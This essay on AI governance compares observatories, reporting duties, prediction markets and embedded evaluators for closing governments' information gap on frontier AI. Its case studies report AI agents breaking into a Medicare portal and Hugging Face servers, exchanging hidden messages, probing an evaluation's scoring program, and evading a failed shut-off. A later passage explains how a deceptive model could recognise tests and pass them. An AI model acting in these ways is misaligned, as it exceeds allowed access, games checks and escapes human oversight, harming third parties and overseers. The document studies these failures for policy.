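# Monitoring institutions and information markets for AI governance

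## What governments do not know about AI development

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They know far more about those models than governments or the public do. Their staff can see what an unreleased model can do, how a training run is going, what went wrong in recent tests and what the company plans to build next. Governments deciding whether and how to regulate AI mostly see finished products and whatever the companies choose to publish.

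Researchers and policymakers have proposed two kinds of remedy: institutions that measure, inspect and report on AI development, and information markets, meaning any markets where the product is information. Both already exist in early forms, and both face problems with access, money and secrecy.

### What developers know and what outsiders see

A company usually tests a new model, and often uses it for its own engineering, before anyone outside can use it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) defines an "internally deployed model" as one that does privileged work inside the developer, such as AI research or generating training data, whether or not customers can use it too. Anthropic, for example, has said that its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's development and reported an average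 fourfold gain in productivity from a preview version.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research for policymakers, confirms that leading companies have more capable systems internally than the public can use, but gives no figure for the gap. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that both companies' unreleased models were "far more powerful" than their released ones, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources. Some insiders want training to stop altogether, so the phrase is best taken as an informed impression. It is still about the best evidence outsiders have, which leaves legislators poorly informed about the gap.

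Training runs are even harder to observe. Companies seldom say what data they train on, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so independent researchers cannot check the work by repeating it. They also cannot watch a run while it happens. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model in training bypassed the company's network filters and contacted an external public chatbot. According to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*, monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shut-off then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it manually. A regulator studying whether emergency shut-offs work would want to know about every such case, but the public knows only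 about those that companies report.

Incident counts show how wide the gap in governments' knowledge may be. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI made six cases of misbehaviour public on September 16. Ten days later, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That total includes failed attempts, and some of the tests resembled red-teaming, in which a company deliberately tries to make its model misbehave, so it should not be read as a count of break-ins the companies had hidden. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) repeats the original report's statement that most of the results are not public and are not known to have caused tangible harm. But officials have no list they could use to separate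 the trivial cases from the serious ones.

Research plans are the least visible of all. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but the announcement gives outsiders little besides a date. According to Charnock and colleagues, a developer could also disclose how long its models work without human steering (seconds, hours or days), what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how much of its computing power goes to internal models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an October 2026 framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, that takes up some of this. Under the framework, companies would have to tell the US government what part AI plays in developing new models.

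Governments know much less about AI models used only inside companies than about released ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) attributes this to a lack of outside scrutiny. Users complain about a released model, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. When only employees use a model, regulators cannot reliably find out that it exists, let alone what it can do or whether staff follow the safety rules. Regulators in other dangerous industries have more access. Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies give trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing.

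Governments do have some information about AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI have let two state testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, attack non-public versions of the filters that guard their models, and the testers found weaknesses. New laws in California and New York explicitly address internal use, but they require confidential summaries of risk, not the underlying test data. Governments may also not share what they learn with the public. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the Trump administration had not published its own framework for frontier models, so the public did not know which models it covered.

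Companies have some good reasons to withhold information. A detailed account of safeguards would help anyone trying to get past them, and Charnock and colleagues add that this could include a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. News that one company had moved much of its computing power to internal research might push its rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose giving general summaries to the public and sensitive detail to regulators or trusted third parties. That seems right, but it leaves the public relying on those regulators or third parties.

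Disclosure rules also cannot reveal what developers do not know about their own systems. In July 2026 OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded in an August technical report that it had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with each other, and that they had been leaving one another messages since May. If a government had asked about the models in June, even an honest developer might have had nothing to report.

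### Why the gap matters for policy

Governments' lack of information about AI development affects when they act. The capabilities of the best systems improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and put into force. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that moves early may commit itself to measures that do not work, while one that waits for firm evidence may have no defence ready when harm comes. Better information would shorten the wait but not remove the dilemma. Officials would learn of a new capability when the developer did, instead of at release or after an accident.

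This lack of knowledge also affects which policy a government picks. A rule that applies at release looks sensible to legislators who believe companies release their best models soon after building them. According to Mills, however, people inside OpenAI and Anthropic have debated whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. If the companies did so, a release rule would miss the systems that prompted it. Kwon and Casper interpret the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, as having this weakness, since its enforcement provisions apply only to systems that a company releases. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) likewise argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. Whether such safeguards are urgent or merely prudent depends on how capable the internal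 models are, which legislators don't know.

Some rules single out models by the amount of computation used to train them. But developers can now make a model more capable by using more computation each time it runs, so two models on the same side of a legal threshold may differ greatly in capability. To tell whether the threshold still covers the right models, a regulator would need figures on how developers run their models internally.

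### Measuring once and measuring repeatedly

"Better information" can mean measurement or monitoring. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), a proposal for public tracking of AI, defines measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as the continued use of such measurements over time. The paper mentions inflation as a number that governments already use to guide policy, and the same distinction applies there. A statistician who prices a basket of goods in March has made a measurement. She needs to price a comparable basket month after month to report a rate of inflation. Central banks act on that rate and on whether it is rising.

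Most close looks inside AI companies have so far been one-off studies. David Rein, a staff member at the research organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools) and found several new vulnerabilities. This was valuable, but it described part of one company's defences at one time. Findings about internal systems go out of date faster than findings about products, because engineers can retrain and reconnect internal systems continuously, without the version numbers and release dates that customers demand. Developers could instead be monitored over time if they reported test scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, as Charnock and colleagues suggest.

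Measuring AI progress differs from measuring inflation in one respect. Bread stays in the consumer price basket for decades, but an AI benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, loses its value once models solve nearly all of them, because the next model has no room to score higher. Whoever monitors AI must therefore keep replacing benchmarks while keeping the results comparable, at a faster pace than any statistical office has had to.

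### Looking and paying

An institution closes the gap by looking. It needs either legal authority to demand information or a developer's permission to come in, and designs differ in how close they get:

- An observatory tracks AI continuously from public data and its own tests, without privileged access to companies.
- An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to that of an employee.
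- A licensed assessor is a private body that a government approves to check developers against publicly set goals.

Many researchers want more information about AI development. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, calls for "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" from frontier developers. But officials with the authority to request information still need to know where to use it. The 2025 bill in Congress would let regulators request code, data and the models themselves, but they would already have to know which company to investigate. Kwon and Casper call this circular because oversight requires information that only oversight could compel.

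In a market, a buyer can close the gap by paying for information, without knowing in advance who has it. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that the knowledge an economy depends on exists only as scattered and often contradictory pieces in the heads of separate people. Much of it, such as which machine is standing idle this week, cannot go into official statistics without losing the detail that made it useful. Prices pass on what matters. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users everywhere economise, though hardly any of them know which happened.

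Supporters of prediction markets apply Hayek's reasoning about dispersed knowledge to events. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so anyone can read the price as a probability. The analogy only partly fits frontier AI. Some relevant knowledge is scattered among contractors, security researchers and the victims of break-ins. But the facts about an unreleased model are known to a small number of people in a few companies, who usually owe their employers confidentiality, so the problem is largely secrecy rather than dispersion. If these people cannot trade, the price reflects the guesses of people who don't know the facts.

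The term "information market" can refer to betting on events, paying for assessments (as when a developer, a government or an insurer buys an outside body's judgement of a model), or buying and selling facts or analysis directly. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) uses the term in the last sense and distinguishes such markets from prediction markets. If an event will show who was right, one can pay people by their accuracy. Otherwise, the price depends on what the buyer thinks the information is worth, which she cannot judge before seeing it. Once she has seen it, she has no need to pay. Economists call this the buyer's inspection paradox.

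*Information Markets and AI Development* (Clark, 2023) uses "information markets" in another sense, which can mislead a reader searching the literature. The handbook chapter, by a co-founder of Anthropic who also co-wrote the 2021 proposal, is about measurement, not betting.

### The break-in contract

A "break-in contract" might pay $1 if an official body confirms, by a set date, that a developer's AI agent broke into a third party's systems, and nothing otherwise. A price of 30 cents implies a chance of roughly 30 per cent. An employee who has read an internal incident log and thinks the true chance is 80 per cent would expect to gain 50 cents on each contract she bought at that price. Her buying would push the price up, though the law may not allow her to buy.

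In September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that OpenAI agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal and reached non-public files. The portal was run by Services Australia, which delivers the country's health and social payments. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency. A prediction market contract on such a break-in pays only once the break-in is confirmed, which may happen months later or never. A contract that expired during those 84 days would have paid nothing unless the agency had discovered the breach itself, even though the breach had already happened.

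The contract's wording also leaves room for dispute. That same week, OpenAI said its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unanticipated ways, but that it did not consider any of this a breach. Someone has to decide whether such an episode counts, and that decision resolves the contract, so traders will try to predict the decision as well as the event.

The designs compare as follows. Redaction, in the third row, means the removal of passages from an assessment before publication at the developer's request.

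| Design | Who looks | What they see | Who pays | Who hears the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observatory | Public or non-profit analysts | Public data and their own tests | Government or donors | Everyone |
| Reporting duty | The developer's own staff | Whatever the law lists | The developer | A regulator, and sometimes the public |
| Embedded evaluator | An outsider working in the company | Internal models, records and staff, as far as the developer allows | Varies: donors, government or the developer | The developer, then the public after any redaction |
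| Licensed assessor | A private body with government approval | What the licence entitles it to inspect | Varies: the developer or a separate fund | The developer and the government |
| Prediction market | Traders | Whatever each of them happens to know | Losing traders, plus any sponsor | Everyone who can see the price |
| Sale of facts or analysis | The seller | Whatever the seller has found out | The buyer | The buyer, until someone passes it on |

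## Public observatories and reporting duties

Observatories are cheaper and easier to set up than reporting duties because they do not need any company's permission, but they cannot examine unreleased models. Reporting duties, which require developers to tell a government what they know, can cover unreleased models, though only if developers notice what those models do.

### A government observatory

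In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark proposed an early design for an observatory. They wanted governments to measure both the AI systems already on the market and the research likely to produce the next ones.

Whittlestone and Clark's main example of systems on the market was facial recognition. In 2018 an academic audit called Gender Shades found that products from IBM, Microsoft and others worked less consistently for some genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. A year later the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, tested more than a hundred such systems and also found large disparities. Both were occasional audits, but companies keep retraining their products, so Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments continuously test whatever is on sale.

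To monitor research, governments would count papers to see which fields were attracting attention (computer vision made up 31.7 per cent of AI preprints in 2020) and follow scores on the tests each field uses. They would also track inputs such as computing power, data, funding and talent. Inputs can give earlier warning than test scores, because a company has to assemble chips before it can train a model on them.

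Each government would then choose a few areas that mattered to it and assess how mature AI was in them. Britain might follow medical diagnosis, where the National Health Service holds useful data. A security ministry might compare research on software that attacks other software with research on software that defends against such attacks, and fund defence if attack research was advancing faster. Some areas lack good tests. Amazon ran a yearly contest for warehouse robots from 2015 to 2017 and then dropped it, apparently because progress was slower than the company had hoped. Whittlestone and Clark thought governments should consider how to create better tests for such areas.

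They favored keeping the core of the work inside government because officials who do the measuring are close to those who make the decisions and can measure what a decision needs. The state also gains staff who understand the technology, and it can reuse the data for later questions. Think-tank projects may not last, and they lack government-level access to national data. Outside researchers could still do much of the work if government set the objectives and kept the core datasets and tools.

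Whittlestone and Clark also saw how this could go wrong. A government might set up a measurement body that had no link to the people making policy and produced numbers nobody used. They therefore suggested starting with small pilots, each tied to a policy need:

- survey AI datasets to find out whom they leave out, and pay for data to fill the gaps
- use publication data to compare the country's AI research with that of others
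- hold competitions that measure progress in a chosen field, such as industrial robotics
- fund better tests in commercially important fields
- track which economically important tasks AI systems have begun to do
- record cases of harm from AI across the country
- follow the adoption of AI, or spending on it, in each sector
- monitor who controls the talent, data and computing power behind AI progress

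The last of these comes closest to the problem of frontier developers, but even there governments would study only what an ordinary customer could buy. Whittlestone and Clark expressly did not advocate privileged access to companies' internal intellectual property. That limit was reasonable in 2021, when most of the systems that worried policymakers were products. But a government that had followed their design would still know nothing about a model that a company used only internally.

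Clark's 2023 handbook chapter focuses on the technical literature. AI researchers already use shared tests to judge one another's work, which Clark treats as informal self-regulation. He recommends that governments build infrastructure for monitoring AI publications and connect it to policymaking, so that regulators' demands influence what gets measured.

Governments can track AI development through publications only if companies continue to publish. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, note that AI companies used to disclose the computing power and design of their large models at release. OpenAI declined to do so for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. A government that monitors publications will therefore learn much more about university research than about the models it most needs to understand.

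### How the 2021 predictions turned out

Whittlestone and Clark made three predictions about what would happen if governments did not adopt their proposal. They gave no dates or thresholds, so nobody can score the predictions strictly. Governments have also adopted part of the proposal. Britain and the United States, for instance, have set up government bodies to test AI.

The second prediction has held up best. It was that the information gap between companies and governments would widen, new systems would surprise policymakers, and hurried, ill-informed lawmaking would follow. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. These models were soon at the centre of the debate. Mulani and Whittlestone describe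 policymaking after ChatGPT's launch as "hasty and panicked". Whittlestone co-wrote both the prediction and this assessment, so the European example is the stronger evidence.

Whittlestone and Clark's first prediction was that companies would deploy harmful AI and governments would lack the tools to respond. Governments have lacked the tools, but some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved models that companies had not deployed. Whittlestone and Clark were thinking about products and did not foresee that a model could break into a government website while still in training.

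The third prediction was that private money would fill the gap with measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests. The record is mixed. Much of the best-known outside measurement comes from non-profit groups that depend heavily on philanthropy. But OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems built by the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, after OpenAI had announced a record score on the test. No one has shown that this arrangement distorted the results, but a government using such a test would want to know who had paid for it and who had seen the answers.

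### Observatories at work

Epoch AI comes closest to the observatory that Whittlestone and Clark described, except that it is a private non-profit. Its staff collect figures from papers, company announcements, satellite images and building permits. They publish databases of AI models, chips and data centres, along with estimates of how much computing power each model took to train. Where a company does not disclose that figure, Epoch estimates it from public details such as the number of chips and the length of the training run.

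Epoch also publishes a Capabilities Index, which deals with the problem of comparing models that took different tests. The index assumes that a model's expected score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch fits all these quantities together from a large table of scores. If some models have taken both an old test and a new one, their results link the two tests, so Epoch can place models that never took the same test on one scale. Statisticians use much the same method to compare pupils who sat different exam papers.

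Stanford University's AI Index, whose steering committee Clark has co-chaired, is broader in scope. Each year it compiles data on publications, investment, jobs, laws and test results, much of it from other organisations. According to its 2025 edition, industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 per cent the year before. Such data is useful background for legislators, but an annual report is slow for a technology that changes from month to month.

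The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, tracks harm from AI through its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to group news articles from around the world by event and classify them. The monitor provides a running count of incidents by country, industry and type of harm. A rise in the count can mean that AI is doing more damage or that journalists are writing more about it, and it is hard to tell which from the monitor alone. The AI Incident Database, set up by the non-profit Partnership on AI, has more than 2,000 reports, according to Kolt and colleagues, but they note that it covers tangible harm from deployed systems and leaves out near misses and anticipated risks.

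The UK AI Security Institute is only partly an observatory, since companies give it early access to some models by agreement. It runs its own tests and publishes the combined results. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, the institute reported that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, compared with roughly a tenth in early 2024. It could report this trend because it had set the tasks itself and kept testing new models on them. It did not name the models behind individual results, so readers could not tell which company's model posed the greatest risk.

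### Where outside measurement breaks down

AI benchmarks become outdated quickly, and Clark writes in his chapter that they "are becoming irrelevant at an increasing rate". Whittlestone and Clark suggested tracking SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks released in 2019, but models had passed its human baseline by January 2021, before the proposal was published. SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, became outdated even faster. The AI Index recorded a best score of 4.4 per cent in 2023 and 71.7 per cent in 2024.

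Epoch's formula shows why a saturated test stops being informative. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty has an expected score of 50 per cent, and a one-unit gain in capability raises that to 73 per cent. If the model is already five units above the test's difficulty, the same gain raises the expected score only from 99.3 to 99.8 per cent, a difference that a few wrongly marked questions could hide.

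METR, the research organisation whose staff member tested Anthropic's monitoring system, measures models by the length of the tasks they can do. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve of success against task length. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success. This scale has no maximum score, so it should last longer than an ordinary test. But METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's time horizon. If a model completes most of the longest tasks in the set, its time horizon lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on a handful of tasks. This has happened with the strongest recent models, and METR no longer regards its current tasks as a reliable measure at the top of the range. Longer tasks would fix the problem,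 but METR would have to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

Observatories cannot test unreleased models, however good their tests are, because they have no way to run the models. The OpenAI model that broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 was an experimental system that OpenAI never meant to release. Monitors that rely on news reports could not have listed the break-in until the government announced it three months later.

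### Asking developers to report

One response is to ask companies for the missing information. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a voluntary pilot in which developers would send the British government "training run reports" on their largest or most general models. Each report would give the amount of computing power, the type, number and location of the chips, and the results of the company's tests, including tests for dangerous abilities. Developers would send a first version before training and fuller ones during training and around release. Ideally the government would have at least a month's notice of both the training run and the release.

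The British government had already secured promises of early access to some models. Mulani and Whittlestone argue that access cannot replace the reports. Companies run some tests that officials lack the skill to run, and nobody can work out the size of a training run by using the finished model. Companies can also report on a model before it exists. The pilot would have needed only a policy manager and two technical experts. That seems a small team for reading every leading company's test results, but the pilot would have cost little.

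Kolt and colleagues worked out a fuller system, which could be voluntary or compulsory. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, so the design partly reflects what a developer might accept. They sort the information into three groups and decide who receives each one:

- *Development and deployment* covers current and planned training runs, computing power, data and intended uses. Only governments receive this, because it is commercially sensitive.
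- *Risks and harms* covers safety test results, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous abilities such as deception or hacking. Governments, other developers and independent experts all receive it.
- *Mitigations* covers technical safeguards, security and internal rules, including cases in which those rules failed. It goes to the same three audiences.

A developer whose model has learned to cheat on tests can help competitors avoid the same mistake by telling them about it. To discourage free-riding, Kolt and colleagues propose sending such information only to developers that contribute some of their own.

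A company that reports a failure may give evidence to its critics, its rivals and people who want to sue it, so the design includes several protections. An incident report would describe what the model did but not how the company built it. Other developers and outside experts would see some reports without the company's name, although they might guess it from the details. Governments would see the name. A compulsory scheme could add a safe harbour, so that a company would not face liability because of what it reported, and penalties for false or careless reports. In a voluntary scheme, companies could pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they cooperated.

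These protections conflict to some extent. A generous safe harbour encourages candour but may also let a careless company escape the consequences of its mistakes. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a strict duty to hand over test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously so that they have less to report. Safe harbours that cover only prompt and honest reports are probably the best compromise, because they reward the behaviour the government wants without excusing the original failure.

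Kolt and colleagues do not set a deadline, and they leave open whether the trigger should be a date or a level of capability or risk. They say a government needs security, technical skill, the authority to act and independence to receive reports, and concede that governments will have to build much of this.

### Reporting duties and whistleblower protection in law

The European Union, California and New York have since made some reporting compulsory. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health,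 property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law.

A voluntary code of practice under the Act specifies what counts as "undue delay". Developers that sign it agree to send a first report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

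California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The Act exempts these reports from public-records requests, but from 2027 the office must publish an annual anonymised summary of incidents. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

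California's definition of an incident is narrow, and most break-ins by AI agents would fall outside it. It covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), tampering with them, and loss of control over a model, but only if these cause death or injury. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

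New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It builds on California's framework but sets a shorter deadline, requiring developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Reporting duties rely on companies to tell the truth about themselves. Whistleblower protection gives governments a second source, since an employee may know about an incident that managers have decided not to report. California's Act forbids developers to punish employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person within the company about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on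 the investigation to the person who made the report. These protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents, so other employees would have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law.

From August 2, 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers reports of AI Act breaches. The directive protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. New York relies mainly on its general labour law, which protects workers who report activity they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to the public.

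### The Medicare breach

The Australian case shows how delays arise between an incident and a government learning of it. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI intended the model to answer such questions from published statistics.

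The model first tried and failed to reach non-public data at another agency, then turned to the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The model gained access to the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, eastern Australian time (June 18 UTC). It had found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password.

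Nobody noticed the Medicare breach for almost two months. OpenAI found it only because it began reviewing old training and evaluation runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the incident by August 12, but OpenAI waited until September 10 to email Services Australia, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing.

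More delay followed on the government's side. Services Australia's security staff did not see the email until the afternoon of September 11, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began checking it on Monday, September 14, and confirmed the vulnerability the next day. The agency also informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, on September 15, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had already met Sam Altman about a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach in New York on September 23.

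By Australian dates, OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the breach (Tom's Hardware's count of 84 fits a start on June 18, the UTC date). About 54 days passed before OpenAI had documented the incident, and 29 passed afterwards. In the first period, both OpenAI and the Australian government failed to detect the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese promised to investigate why government systems had missed it. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

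OpenAI chose to wait the other 29 days. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* also quotes him as saying that staff had seen the matter as technical and looked for technical counterparts. Both explanations are believable, but neither is a good reason for waiting four weeks.

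The extra time did not produce a reliable account. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords or keys that open computer systems. In a public statement later that month, according to IT-Online, OpenAI listed credentials among what the model had retrieved from Services Australia. The agency needed to know this quickly, because somebody can use a stolen credential until its owner replaces it. A sensible reporting rule would require an early notice, even an incomplete one, followed by corrections. Kwon also said at the hearing that it was better "to inform even with partial information".

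### What a deadline would have changed

Deadlines in existing law and practice roughly indicate how much sooner Australia could have known. None of these rules gave the Australian government a right to be told, so the table shows only what each deadline would have meant if an equivalent Australian rule had applied from August 12.

| Deadline | Latest date for a report | Days before the actual email | Would the breach have counted? |
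|---|---|---|---|
| New York: 72 hours | August 15 | 26 | Doubtful, since the Act targets much larger harms |
| EU code: 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | August 17 | 24 | Possibly, depending on the meaning of "serious" |
| California: 15 days | August 27 | 14 | Almost certainly not |

Even the shortest deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before August 12, because it starts to run only when the company discovers or identifies the incident. A law that covers only catastrophes would not have required a report at all, since nobody died and OpenAI found no evidence that its model had read individual medical records. Kolt and colleagues' definition would have covered the incident, because their examples of reportable cybersecurity incidents include using a system to illegally access private data or enter an unauthorised network, with no minimum level of damage.

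A wide definition would produce many reports. By the October hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents and was still searching for more, according to Information Age. The search cost over $500,000 a day and used AI models running on some 7,000 dedicated processors to read about 50 petabytes of data. An agency that received all the results would need its own way of sorting them. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending reports to the agency with the relevant expertise, which would help as long as one office kept the full list. Otherwise, Australia's problem with the unread inbox could recur at several agencies.

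Faster detection would help more than a shorter deadline. KBC reports Kwon's evidence that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet. He said this had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another break-in within 48 hours. This is one case, described by the company itself, but it suggests that a reporting law should also require developers to monitor their models and keep records, since a company could otherwise meet its deadline while making little effort to detect incidents.

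On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. Albanese's announcement went further, with plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

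Some of the details match what Kolt and colleagues proposed. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics, and the new regulator would evaluate models itself. The government has not said what the reporting deadline will be. It is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI system from breaking the law. The threat of prosecution may make companies more careful, but it would also give staff who find an old breach a reason to consult a lawyer before reporting it, unless the protection for prompt reports also covers criminal charges.

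OpenAI and other companies now support mandatory reporting to varying degrees. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI, which had to invent its own standard, would welcome clear expectations. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. The committee could not check this claim. Under a reporting law, a government can punish a false answer once somebody discovers it, but it needs someone with access to the transcripts to check the answer when it is given.

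## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator can check a developer's statements against the developer's internal records, which an agency that only receives reports cannot do. METR and a few other research groups began working this way at leading AI companies in 2026. The companies have shown these groups unreleased models, training data and internal surveys, but have kept control over much of what the groups publish.

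### Why testing a finished model is not enough

Most outside testing used to happen shortly before a company released a model. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent groups test early checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model still in development. For GPT-5, outside groups tested skills such as hacking, deception and planning laboratory work. Some evaluators get more than 20 working days for such tests, while others get less than a week or no access before release. Even a long test mainly shows what customers could do with the model, and it comes too late to prevent harm the model does during training or internal use.

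In a January 2025 note in its *Updates*, METR argues that testing before deployment is not an adequate way to manage AI risk. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recommends testing at intervals throughout a model's life, for example when a model still in training beats the best previous score on general benchmarks.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation of agents that should have had no contact with one another. METR investigated afterwards and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted from July 11 to 13. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and described the attack as one of 80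 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The attack came before the test of the finished model, so a more careful test could not have prevented it. The models had been leaving one another messages since May, and an outside evaluator with access to the training records might have noticed the messages in time. But OpenAI's own staff had those records and missed the messages, so access does not guarantee detection.

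Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, gives a further reason to distrust tests of finished models. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and a deceptive one could behave well during the test and differently afterwards (Apollo Research, 2026).

Passing a test is much weaker evidence of a model's honesty if a deceptive model could recognise the test. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is secretly working against its developer. The test would expose such a model 80 per cent of the time and would never wrongly flag an honest one. If the model passes, the evaluator can lower the probability to about 2 per cent. Now suppose a deceptive model would recognise the test nine times in ten and behave well whenever it did. The test would then expose it only 8 per cent of the time, and a pass would lower the probability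 from 10 per cent to just over 9.

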